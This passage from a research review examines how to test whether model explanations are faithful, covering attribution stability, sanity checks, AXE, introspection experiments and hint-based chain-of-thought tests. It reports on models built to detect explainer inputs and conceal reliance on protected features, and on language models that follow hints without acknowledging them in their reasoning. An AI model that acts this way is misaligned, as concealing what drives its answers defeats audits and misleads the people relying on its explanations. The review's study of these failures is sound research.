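‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the list of scores for x and the bars stand for distance. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

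A search found an altered copy of a bull mastiff photograph that looked the same to the eye. The classifier's probability for the breed was 0.7308 for one picture and 0.7307 for the other, but the two gradient maps were very different. On handwritten digits, tiny changes affected all seven methods tested, and LIME most of all. Some of LIME's instability may come from its own sampling. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can differ even on the same input. Dividing that difference by the tiny distance between two inputs gives a large number.

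A method could be perfectly stable by this measure without ever running the model. If it returned the same arbitrary scores for every input, the numerator would always be zero.

Smoothing also makes explanations more consistent across similar inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's scores can change from one input to the next, and doubling the spread of the noise halves that limit. The proof holds whether or not the smoothed scores describe the model better than the unsmoothed ones.

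A constant explanation can be correct. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, and it equals the model's weights. Stability alone cannot distinguish this explanation from an arbitrary constant, because both get a perfect score of zero.

### When the model's reasoning changes

An unstable explanation counts against a method only if the model's reasoning stayed the same. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on whether a feature is above 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may test entirely different features, so their correct explanations should differ.

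The reasoning can change even if the output does not. Take a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, and measure Shapley values from a baseline of zeros:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.99 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.505, 0.495 |
| 0.99, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The gradient changes by 100 times the distance between these two inputs, and the Shapley values change by exactly that distance. The gradient is still correct for both inputs, because only the larger number affects the output when either number changes slightly.

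*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) tries to allow for such changes by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal activity. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) points out that the original measure implicitly assumes that a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. The newer measures can avoid penalising an explanation that changed because the model's internal activity did. But comparing the change in the explanation with the change in output makes the gradient look even worse in the table, because the output did not change at all.

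Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested how often a model's reasoning changes when its label stays the same. They built a sentiment classifier in which one part selected about a fifth of the words in a sentence and the other predicted the label from those words alone, so they could see which words the prediction came from. They then replaced some words with others of similar meaning, looking for versions that kept the label but changed the selection. With about 10 per cent of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of sentences had a version in which the classifier selected entirely different words, rising to 50.5 per cent of sentences with 20 per cent replaced.

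A classifier that must select a few words and discard the rest may switch more abruptly than an ordinary one, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere. They do show that an unchanged label is very weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, and with only two labels even random reasoning would keep the label half the time. Ju and colleagues recommend testing on models trained to resist small changes and leaving out predictions made with low confidence. These steps make a change of reasoning less likely but don't rule it out.

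Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the problem themselves. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and think an explanation should include the noise if the purpose is to debug the classifier, but not if people want to understand the object in the picture. A faithful explanation has to include it. Their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), reports that most explanation methods are unstable even when the model is robust. This would be a serious failing if "robust" meant that the model's reasoning stayed stable as well as its output.

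The stability check is more informative on a transparent model. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier with two features, but their explanations of a small neural network on the same kind of data varied considerably. Unstable explanations of the linear classifier would have been due to a flaw in the methods.

### Same explanation, same output

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from the explanations instead. If two inputs get the same explanation, the model should give them the same label. In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". For an input x, and another input x′ drawn at random from the data, they define

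consistency = P(x′ has the same label as x, given that it has the same explanation),

sufficiency = P(x′ has the same label as x, given that x's explanation is true of it).

Consistency and sufficiency are then each averaged over all inputs. Another photograph with a zebra might get the explanation "contains a baobab tree". That photograph counts towards the sufficiency of the zebra explanation but not towards its consistency. Sufficiency has a different meaning in removal tests.

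A constant explanation scores worse on consistency than on stability. If the model labels a share p of inputs positive, and all inputs get the same explanation, consistency is p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.5 this is 0.5, the lowest possible value with two labels. But for p = 0.9 it is 0.82, so an empty explanation like this can score quite well on unbalanced data.

The opposite extreme is to highlight every word of a review. Only identical reviews then share an explanation, so consistency and sufficiency are both 1. In practice, researchers estimate the two measures from a sample, and the estimator of Dasgupta and colleagues counts an explanation that appears only once as 0. Highlighting every word therefore scored 0.0 on samples of 1,000 film reviews. Estimated consistency was 0.69 for highlighting the word with the largest weight in the linear model and 0.37 for always highlighting the first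 word. The 0.37 must be partly due to first words that occurred only once, because true consistency cannot fall below 0.5 with two labels.

To see how much data the estimate needs, they used decision trees that served as both model and explanation. Each input's explanation was its path through the tree, so the true value was 1. A small sample was enough for a tree with 64 leaves, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9. A low estimate can therefore mean that the sample is too small for the number of possible explanations, even when the explanations are faithful.

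SHAP is perfectly consistent by construction, because its scores add up to the output minus a fixed constant, so inputs with equal scores must have equal outputs. But without rounding, its estimated consistency was at most 0.03 on six datasets, because exact scores rarely repeat. Coarse rounding raised the estimate from 0.02 to 0.95 on adult income data but left it at zero on chess position data.

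Even if a method really were perfectly consistent, that would not make its scores faithful. A method could assign the sum of the SHAP values to the first feature and zero to the rest, and inputs with equal explanations would still have equal outputs. The measure assumes that an explanation should contain enough information to recover the output, but an explanation can do that without identifying what the model relied on. Conversely, the gradient of a linear model is a correct explanation, but nobody can work out an input's label from the weights alone.

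### Randomising the network

An explanation of a trained network should presumably change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared the explanations for these networks with those for a network trained on the true labels.

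Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative signals on the way back, did not change however many layers were randomised, and nor did its combination with Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input pass depends on how researchers compare the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, and the maps were also similar by measures that ignored the signs of the scores. When the team kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so if a digit's background is all zeros, it scores zero whatever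 the weights are.

The test assumes that a random network responds to different parts of the image than a trained one. If a picture contains only one object, both networks may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps could be correct for both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise one of them. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

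This weakens the case against guided backpropagation in general, but not the original result for ordinary photographs. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, a developer can't use that map to find out what the trained network has learned.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because even a method that just fed the weights into a random number generator would pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised, and suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A gradient map may therefore change simply because it has become noisier.

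A constant explanation that ignores the model fails the test, as it should. But a method that returned the network's first-layer weights for every image would pass. It would also be perfectly stable, yet it wouldn't explain why any particular image got its label.

### Agreement between methods

Some researchers compare a new explanation method with established ones and treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness. DFKI's overview lists many such studies, often with SHAP as the standard, and cites a warning that methods may agree because they share the same biases.

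In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradient-based scores. They expected two good measures of importance to agree, though they did not regard gradients as the truth. They also found very different attention weights that led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights, chosen separately for each input, did not come from a trained model. They added that attention could provide an explanation without providing the only one.

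*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) states the assumption behind the comparison, that a trained model can have only one ranking of features for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. The linear model with three features is a counterexample, since its gradient, (2, −1, 0.5), and gradient times input, (2, −4, 5), are both correct but rank the features differently.

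Krishna, Han and colleagues studied disagreement among practitioners, who often settle it with improvised rules, and compared explanations in several ways. Applied to these two correct explanations, their measures give:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of features with the same sign | 1 |
| Share of features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Share of pairs in the same order | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 |

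Jukić and colleagues think that rank correlation exaggerates disagreement. They imagine two explanations of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" by far the highest score, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders, with scores between 0.01 and 0.06. Kendall's tau is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99. On real film reviews, the choice of measure also made a large difference:

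| Methods compared | LSTM, Kendall | LSTM, Pearson | DistilBERT, Kendall | DistilBERT, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Their argument for Pearson's correlation is sound where the remaining words hardly matter, but a higher figure alone is not a reason to prefer a measure. The second row also compares two similarly built methods, as Neely and colleagues did. DeepLIFT and the version of SHAP based on it agreed perfectly on the LSTM, at 1.00.

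Jukić and colleagues also raised agreement by changing how they trained the models. One technique penalises a network when its internal representations of the words in a text become too similar. For the LSTM on a question-sorting task, it raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.52 to 0.98. They take this as a sign that mixed-up representations cause much of the disagreement. It may also mean that the new network treats words more independently, like a linear model, for which several of these methods give the same explanation. Either way, agreement on the new network is little help to someone who has to explain the old one.

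The methods agreed less on texts that were easy for the models to learn than on ambiguous ones. Easy texts may contain several words that are each enough for the right answer, like the two "greats" in the toy classifier, and correct methods can then divide the credit between those words differently.

### Predicting the output from the marked features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, judge an explanation by whether the features it marks as important predict the model's output. Their test, AXE, works on data in tables and never runs the model on an artificial input. For each row of the table, it proceeds as follows:

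1. Take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k rows that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original row.

The score is the share of rows for which the prediction is right. In one example, a neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and four methods gave different explanations, with LIME counting body mass index in favour of the prediction and SHAP counting it against. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Each neighbour is worth 0.2, so the difference between SHAP and integrated gradients was one patient.

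The main experiment used models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. On real data, these models base their predictions on a protected feature, such as race or gender. When they detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, they switch to a harmless feature, so the explanation names that one instead. For ten such models, Rawal and colleagues compared explanations that named the protected feature with ones that named a harmless feature. AXE rated the correct explanation, the one naming the protected feature, higher every time. Of two measures based on altering features and observing the output, one failed for three models and the other for seven.

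AXE succeeds because the deception affects only artificial inputs, which AXE doesn't use. The correct explanation is also constant here, since the model relies on the same feature for everyone. AXE scored it between 0.96 and 1.00, so unlike the stability measure, AXE can distinguish a correct constant explanation from an arbitrary one. But the harmless features, which the models did not use on real data, still scored between 0.68 and 0.77. One can often guess the output without the right feature, so a score of 0.7 means little without a comparison.

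AXE assumes that if a feature predicts the output, the model relied on it. Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's postcode, and race is closely correlated with postcode in the data. An explanation that names race will score almost as well as one that names postcode. If one column were an exact copy of another, naming the unused copy would score just as well, because both columns would give the same neighbours. AXE can therefore detect hidden use of race, but it can also support a false accusation that a model uses race.

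In the follow-up paper *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions, known as Rashomon sets. They reuse the 2025 experiment, so the paper adds no new evidence, but they make a further argument against using a linear model's coefficients as a reference. Models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) give their features different relative importance, yet a score that compares only rankings and signs can't distinguish them. This is a fair objection to such scores, though comparing the numerical values would avoid it.

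Rawal and colleagues also want an evaluation to favour different explanations when two models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE can do this only if the predictions differ somewhere in the data, because it uses only the model's predictions. A given explanation therefore gets the same AXE score for each of the linear models that use different copies of the same temperature. Distinguishing those models requires artificial inputs, which AXE was designed to avoid.

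## The three references applied to explanations written by language models

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary language, either after they answer or in visible reasoning that they write first. This reasoning is part of the input from which the model generates its answer, so it can influence that answer.

### Concepts and omissions

A feature attribution can only point to parts of the input. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that written explanations are not confined to the input text. Asked about the nap review, a language model might write that the reviewer is being sarcastic. A list of the words that the model relied on can't confirm or refute that explanation, because sarcasm is not one of the words in the review. A removal test doesn't help either, because nobody can delete the sarcasm without changing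 the rest of the sentence.

A written explanation can also omit what decided the answer without saying anything false, as "The reviewer calls the film great" may do. An attribution scores every word, so a score of zero for "nap" is a claim that may be wrong, whereas a written explanation that doesn't mention "nap" makes no claim about it. Researchers disagree about whether a true explanation that leaves out the deciding factor is unfaithful or only incomplete.

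### Reporting weights learned from examples

The nearest thing to a known reference comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the higher value of

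w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's value for attribute i, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights. Common sense could not supply them, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

Training a model on a rule does not guarantee that it learns the rule, just as planting a cue does not guarantee that the model uses it. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best accounted for those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers used the estimated weights as the reference instead of the intended ones, so a model that had learned the wrong weight for ceiling height would get credit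 for reporting that weight.

To get the reports, they gave each model ten more pairs of options per character, and asked only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Every question was in a separate conversation, so the models could not work out their weights by looking back at their choices. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones:

| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
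|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the original models could not guess the weights. The last row shows results for models trained on correct reports for half of the characters and tested on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

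The reference is less certain than the coefficients of a linear model. It comes from the model's choices, not the network's parameters, and it describes those choices as a weighted sum whether or not the network computes one. Estimating five weights from fifty choices also leaves some error, so even a perfect report would have a correlation below 1, and the figures in the table are probably slightly too low.

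*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different doubt, which Plunkett and colleagues share. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked. The model would then report accurately without monitoring its own decision. This possibility doesn't change how accurate the reports were in this experiment, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to trust such reports where nobody can check them.

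### Using weights without being able to report them

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with the open-weight Qwen3 models and followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training. At an early checkpoint, its choices already matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. A model can therefore use weights for some time before it can report them.

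The smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices well but ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this.

They also looked for the difference inside the models by training 32 pairs of small add-on modules. Each pair was for one new character, with one module on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. They used integrated gradients to score how much each part of a module mattered for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the two lists of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. This fits the idea that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the two groups' similarity values overlap, so the measure can't be used to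 tell whether a particular model is faithful. All the accurate reporters also used the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones the early checkpoint, so other effects of longer training could have contributed to the difference.

Another of their experiments is more direct because it changed where a model could store its preferences. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the later layers to put it into words.

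### Hints

Hint tests work on a model as it is, whereas fine-tuning a model to have known preferences changes it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced these tests by adding misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always (A). The features changed the models' answers, but the visible reasoning did not mention them.

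Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice medical question. When a researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, the model answers C. Only the hint is new, so it presumably changed the answer. If the explanation gives only medical reasons for C, it leaves out the hint's influence. The inference resembles the agreement check that swaps "link" for "links", but here the model also has to mention the hint in its explanation.

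The usual score is the share of explanations that name the hint as a reason, counting only questions where the model changes its answer to the hinted option when the hint is added. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained scores of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

We can only presume that the hint changed the answer, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the second answer might have been C without any hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) separates what such a test shows from what people read into it. The test shows that one sampled answer was different when the hint was there, and that the text did not mention the hint. It is a further inference that the model first settled on the answer and then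 made up the reasoning.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Suppose 20 of 100 answers change to the hinted option when a hint is added, and nine of the 20 explanations mention the hint, giving a score of 45 per cent. If five of those answers would also have changed to that option if the questions were asked again without the hint, the hint caused only 15 changes. If all nine mentions are among those 15, the other five explanations correctly omit the hint, and the correct score is 60 per cent.

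Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that chance changes spread evenly over the other options. With four options, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted option. If ten answers move to those two, about five should have moved to the hinted option by chance.

The assumption fails when the hint is correct, as the post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* (2026) explains. The post reports tests run with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Since a hint must point away from the model's first answer, a correct hint can only be used on a question the model got wrong. The model may well solve that question by itself on a second attempt, so chance changes favour the hinted option. The author asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped any that the model ever got right, which removed about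 41 per cent of them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* uses correct hints on questions the model first got wrong, so some of the changes it labels as hint-induced may be second attempts that succeeded.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measure the chance rate instead of assuming it. Their score is

Δ is the share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it, minus the share where it chooses the same option when given no hint.

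This correction is cautious because the second term is the most that chance could have contributed. Apart from sampling error, Δ cannot be higher than the rate at which hints changed answers and went unmentioned. Across eleven models, Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Each model answered only 60 questions, so 0.03 is about two questions and hardly distinguishable from zero, but 0.38 is too large for chance to explain.

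Another solution is to make accidental matches unlikely. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answers correctly, then hints at a wrong answer, and it asks open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones. A model that first calculated 42 will seldom arrive at a hinted 57 by accident.

### One model, three scores

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test, 59 per cent in one by Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and 74.8 per cent in Young's. The studies use different hints, and Young's are more explicit than Chen and colleagues'. The studies also use different judges, the language models that read each explanation and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

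Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and scored the explanations in two ways. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other procedure first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to three language models. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each accepted:

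| Explanations | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 69.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| Hints from a professor | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hints in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by the first method and first by the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The word search accepts any mention of the professor, even if the model then reasons independently, which probably explains most of the difference for that hint. The Redwood post found a similar effect in R1's reasoning. Claude 3 Opus accepted far fewer explanations than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its figure was close to Chen and colleagues'.

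Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but a large difference within one study can be informative. Chua and Evans gave the same test to R1 and to a DeepSeek model without R1's training in reasoning. The model without that training described the influence of the cue only 7 per cent of the time. Young's scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young ran each question only once without a hint and did not subtract answer changes that happened by chance, so some of the lower scores may be too low.

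The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. By a rough keyword count, Young's models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6 per cent. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint but suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the final answer omits the hint because it is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

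The Redwood post covers thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found that every model still followed some hints, although Anthropic had written in the documents accompanying its models that hint tests no longer worked because newer models hardly used the hints. The newer Claude models did follow hints less often than the older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. For the newest models, however, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

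All thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Dropping the questions that a model could sometimes solve without help reduced the gap to 19 points, so much of it had come from answers that changed by chance. Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate, because a model given a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer and may then no longer need the hint.

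### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, so in their view the explanation may only be incomplete. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also describes the failure as incompleteness, but counts incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness.

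Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 answers to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k answers that followed the hint also mentioned it. For a small Gemma model given hints from a professor, the probability was close to 0.9 at k = 16. They take the rise with k as a sign that there was more to report than fitted into one explanation.

But the figure must rise with k whenever an explanation has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each explanation mentions it with probability 0.13, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. A user who reads one explanation would still learn about the hint only 13 per cent of the time. For other hints the figure hardly rose, which Zaman and Srivastava consider evidence against this reading, but it would also hardly rise if the probability of a mention were near zero.

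Another problem is that the judge was right only 36 per cent of the time when it found a mention of the hint, and one false alarm among 16 explanations is enough to count as a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other analyses on explanations without hint words and reached the same conclusions, but that check does not correct this figure.

They also measured whether the reasoning carries the hint's influence even when it doesn't mention the hint. Let x be the question without the hint, c the reasoning the model writes for it, and c′ the reasoning it writes when the hint is present. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer after reading x and c, the indirect effect is the average of

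p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The question is the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the reasoning. For hints from a professor, the effect was clearly positive for all three small models on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer rather than being added after the decision, but it is not evidence that the reasoning was a faithful account of the decision, because an invented argument for C would also make C more likely.

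Zaman and Srivastava are right that a hint test checks only whether the explanation reports one known influence. Whether or not an explanation mentions the hint, the rest of it may be accurate or wrong. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* adds that nobody should expect a model to mention a feature it does not recognise, such as a pattern in the order of the answers. Even so, someone who relies on an explanation would want to know that a professor's opinion had changed the answer. Calling the explanation incomplete does not make it more useful to them if they can't count on it to include that influence.

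### Edits that change the answer

Hint tests need a cue that points to a particular answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid needing such a cue by training a helper model to insert words that change the answer. An explanation failed the test if it did not mention the inserted words.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* illustrates the test with a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. The model correctly answers that "3! = 2x3" follows from "3! = 1x2x3". Changing the second statement to "3! = one times 2x3" doesn't alter its meaning, but the model now answers that it doesn't follow, and its explanation is only that 2x3 = 3!. The explanation fails the test because it omits the inserted "one times".

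As Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged, an inserted word can change the answer by making the model rely on something else. If inserting "supposedly" before "great" led a classifier to give more weight to "nap", an explanation that named only "nap" might be a fair account of the new answer. This is less likely with a hint, because the hint names the answer that the model then chooses. Atanasova and colleagues also checked whether explanations mentioned the inserted words by comparing wording, not meaning, so a paraphrase could fail.

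Their second test turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input, and the explanation fails if the model's answer changes. It is similar to the sufficiency test for marked words. Up to 14 per cent of explanations failed on one dataset and up to 40 per cent on another. The rules for building the new inputs differed by dataset, so the gap may have little to do with the explanations.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

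*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank) argues that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with one another, but a model might produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. The paper argues that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and that researchers can't judge faithfulness without looking inside the model.

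How far this argument applies depends on what an explanation claims. If a model writes that it ignored the professor's opinion, but its answer reliably changes with that opinion, its outputs alone can refute the explanation. Outputs may not be enough to refute a description of the steps of a calculation. Hao's two networks gave the same answers by different mechanisms, so comparing their answers could not have shown which description belonged to which network. In comparing choosing with reporting, Atkinson and colleagues tried to provide the internal evidence that Parcalabescu and Frank ask for, though only for preferences that researchers had instilled.

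Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to score how much each input token contributed to the answer. It then scores how much each input token contributed to every token of the explanation and combines those results. The more similar the two sets of contributions, the higher the CC-SHAP score. The measure does not edit the input to set up a test case. They present it as a finer measure of self-consistency, not as a test of faithfulness.

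This caution is justified, because an input can contribute similarly to the answer and the explanation without the explanation mentioning it. Suppose a professor's hint makes a model choose C and invent a medical argument for C. The hint then contributes heavily to both the answer and the explanation, which should raise the CC-SHAP score. But the explanation would fail a hint test because it doesn't mention the professor.

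Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the earlier tests on eleven open models and five tasks. The tests often gave different results for the same model and data. CC-SHAP agreed most with the edit test. Models trained for conversation were more self-consistent than the versions they came from, but self-consistency had no clear relation to model size.

### Testing the tests with edited knowledge

When tests disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. To find out, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built pairs of explanations, one that should be faithful and one that should not. They call this method Causal Diagnosticity and describe it in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*.

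In their example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in which it scores the faithful one higher.

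Besides CC-SHAP and the edit test, they examined simulatability, which asks whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. They also included four tests from Lanham and colleagues (2023) that tamper with the visible reasoning:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Filler tokens replace it with dots.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into it.
- Paraphrasing rewords it.

The answer should change in the first three tests and stay the same in the last. Zaman and Srivastava scored these four by how far the model's prediction scores moved. Two of their tasks were checking facts and counting the objects of a given kind in a list:

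| Metric | Facts, Qwen2.5 7B | Facts, Gemma 2 9B | Counting, Qwen2.5 7B | Counting, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.466 |
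| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Edit test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Choosing at random would give 0.5, and no metric was significantly better than that for both models on all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases but significantly so in only five. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

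The zeros are weaker evidence against the edit test than they look. The test only passes or fails an explanation, and a tie between the two explanations counts against it. If each verdict were a coin toss, the faithful explanation would get the better one in only a quarter of pairs. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler-token test into a pass-or-fail measure, its score for Qwen on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They also ran the edit test with random adjectives and adverbs instead of training a helper model to find words that change the answer. A random word will seldom change the answer, and when it doesn't, both explanations pass.

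The results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It did so in nearly all cases on the fact-checking task, but in fewer than half on a task about analogies between capital cities. CC-SHAP scored 0.345 for Qwen and 0.898 for Gemma on those analogies when the explanation came after the answer. Neither figure is good evidence about CC-SHAP, because the explanation labelled faithful may not have been faithful.

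In the main experiments, the edit was a false statement in the prompt. A good result on this check does not prove that the model used that statement to reach its answer, because a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence when similar text precedes it. A second method, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, gave lower scores but ranked the metrics in much the same way, so the poor results were not limited to prompt edits.

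Zaman and Srivastava used templates or another language model to write most of the explanations, so that each one included the edited fact. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the metrics' scores were generally lower. On the analogy and counting tasks, its explanations often omitted the edit, so a metric had little basis for distinguishing the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one.

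## Where the three kinds of test agree and conflict

Most studies of explanation methods use only one kind of test. A few have applied two kinds to the same explanations, or used one kind to check another, and the results often conflict.

### Agreement and consistency in the same language models

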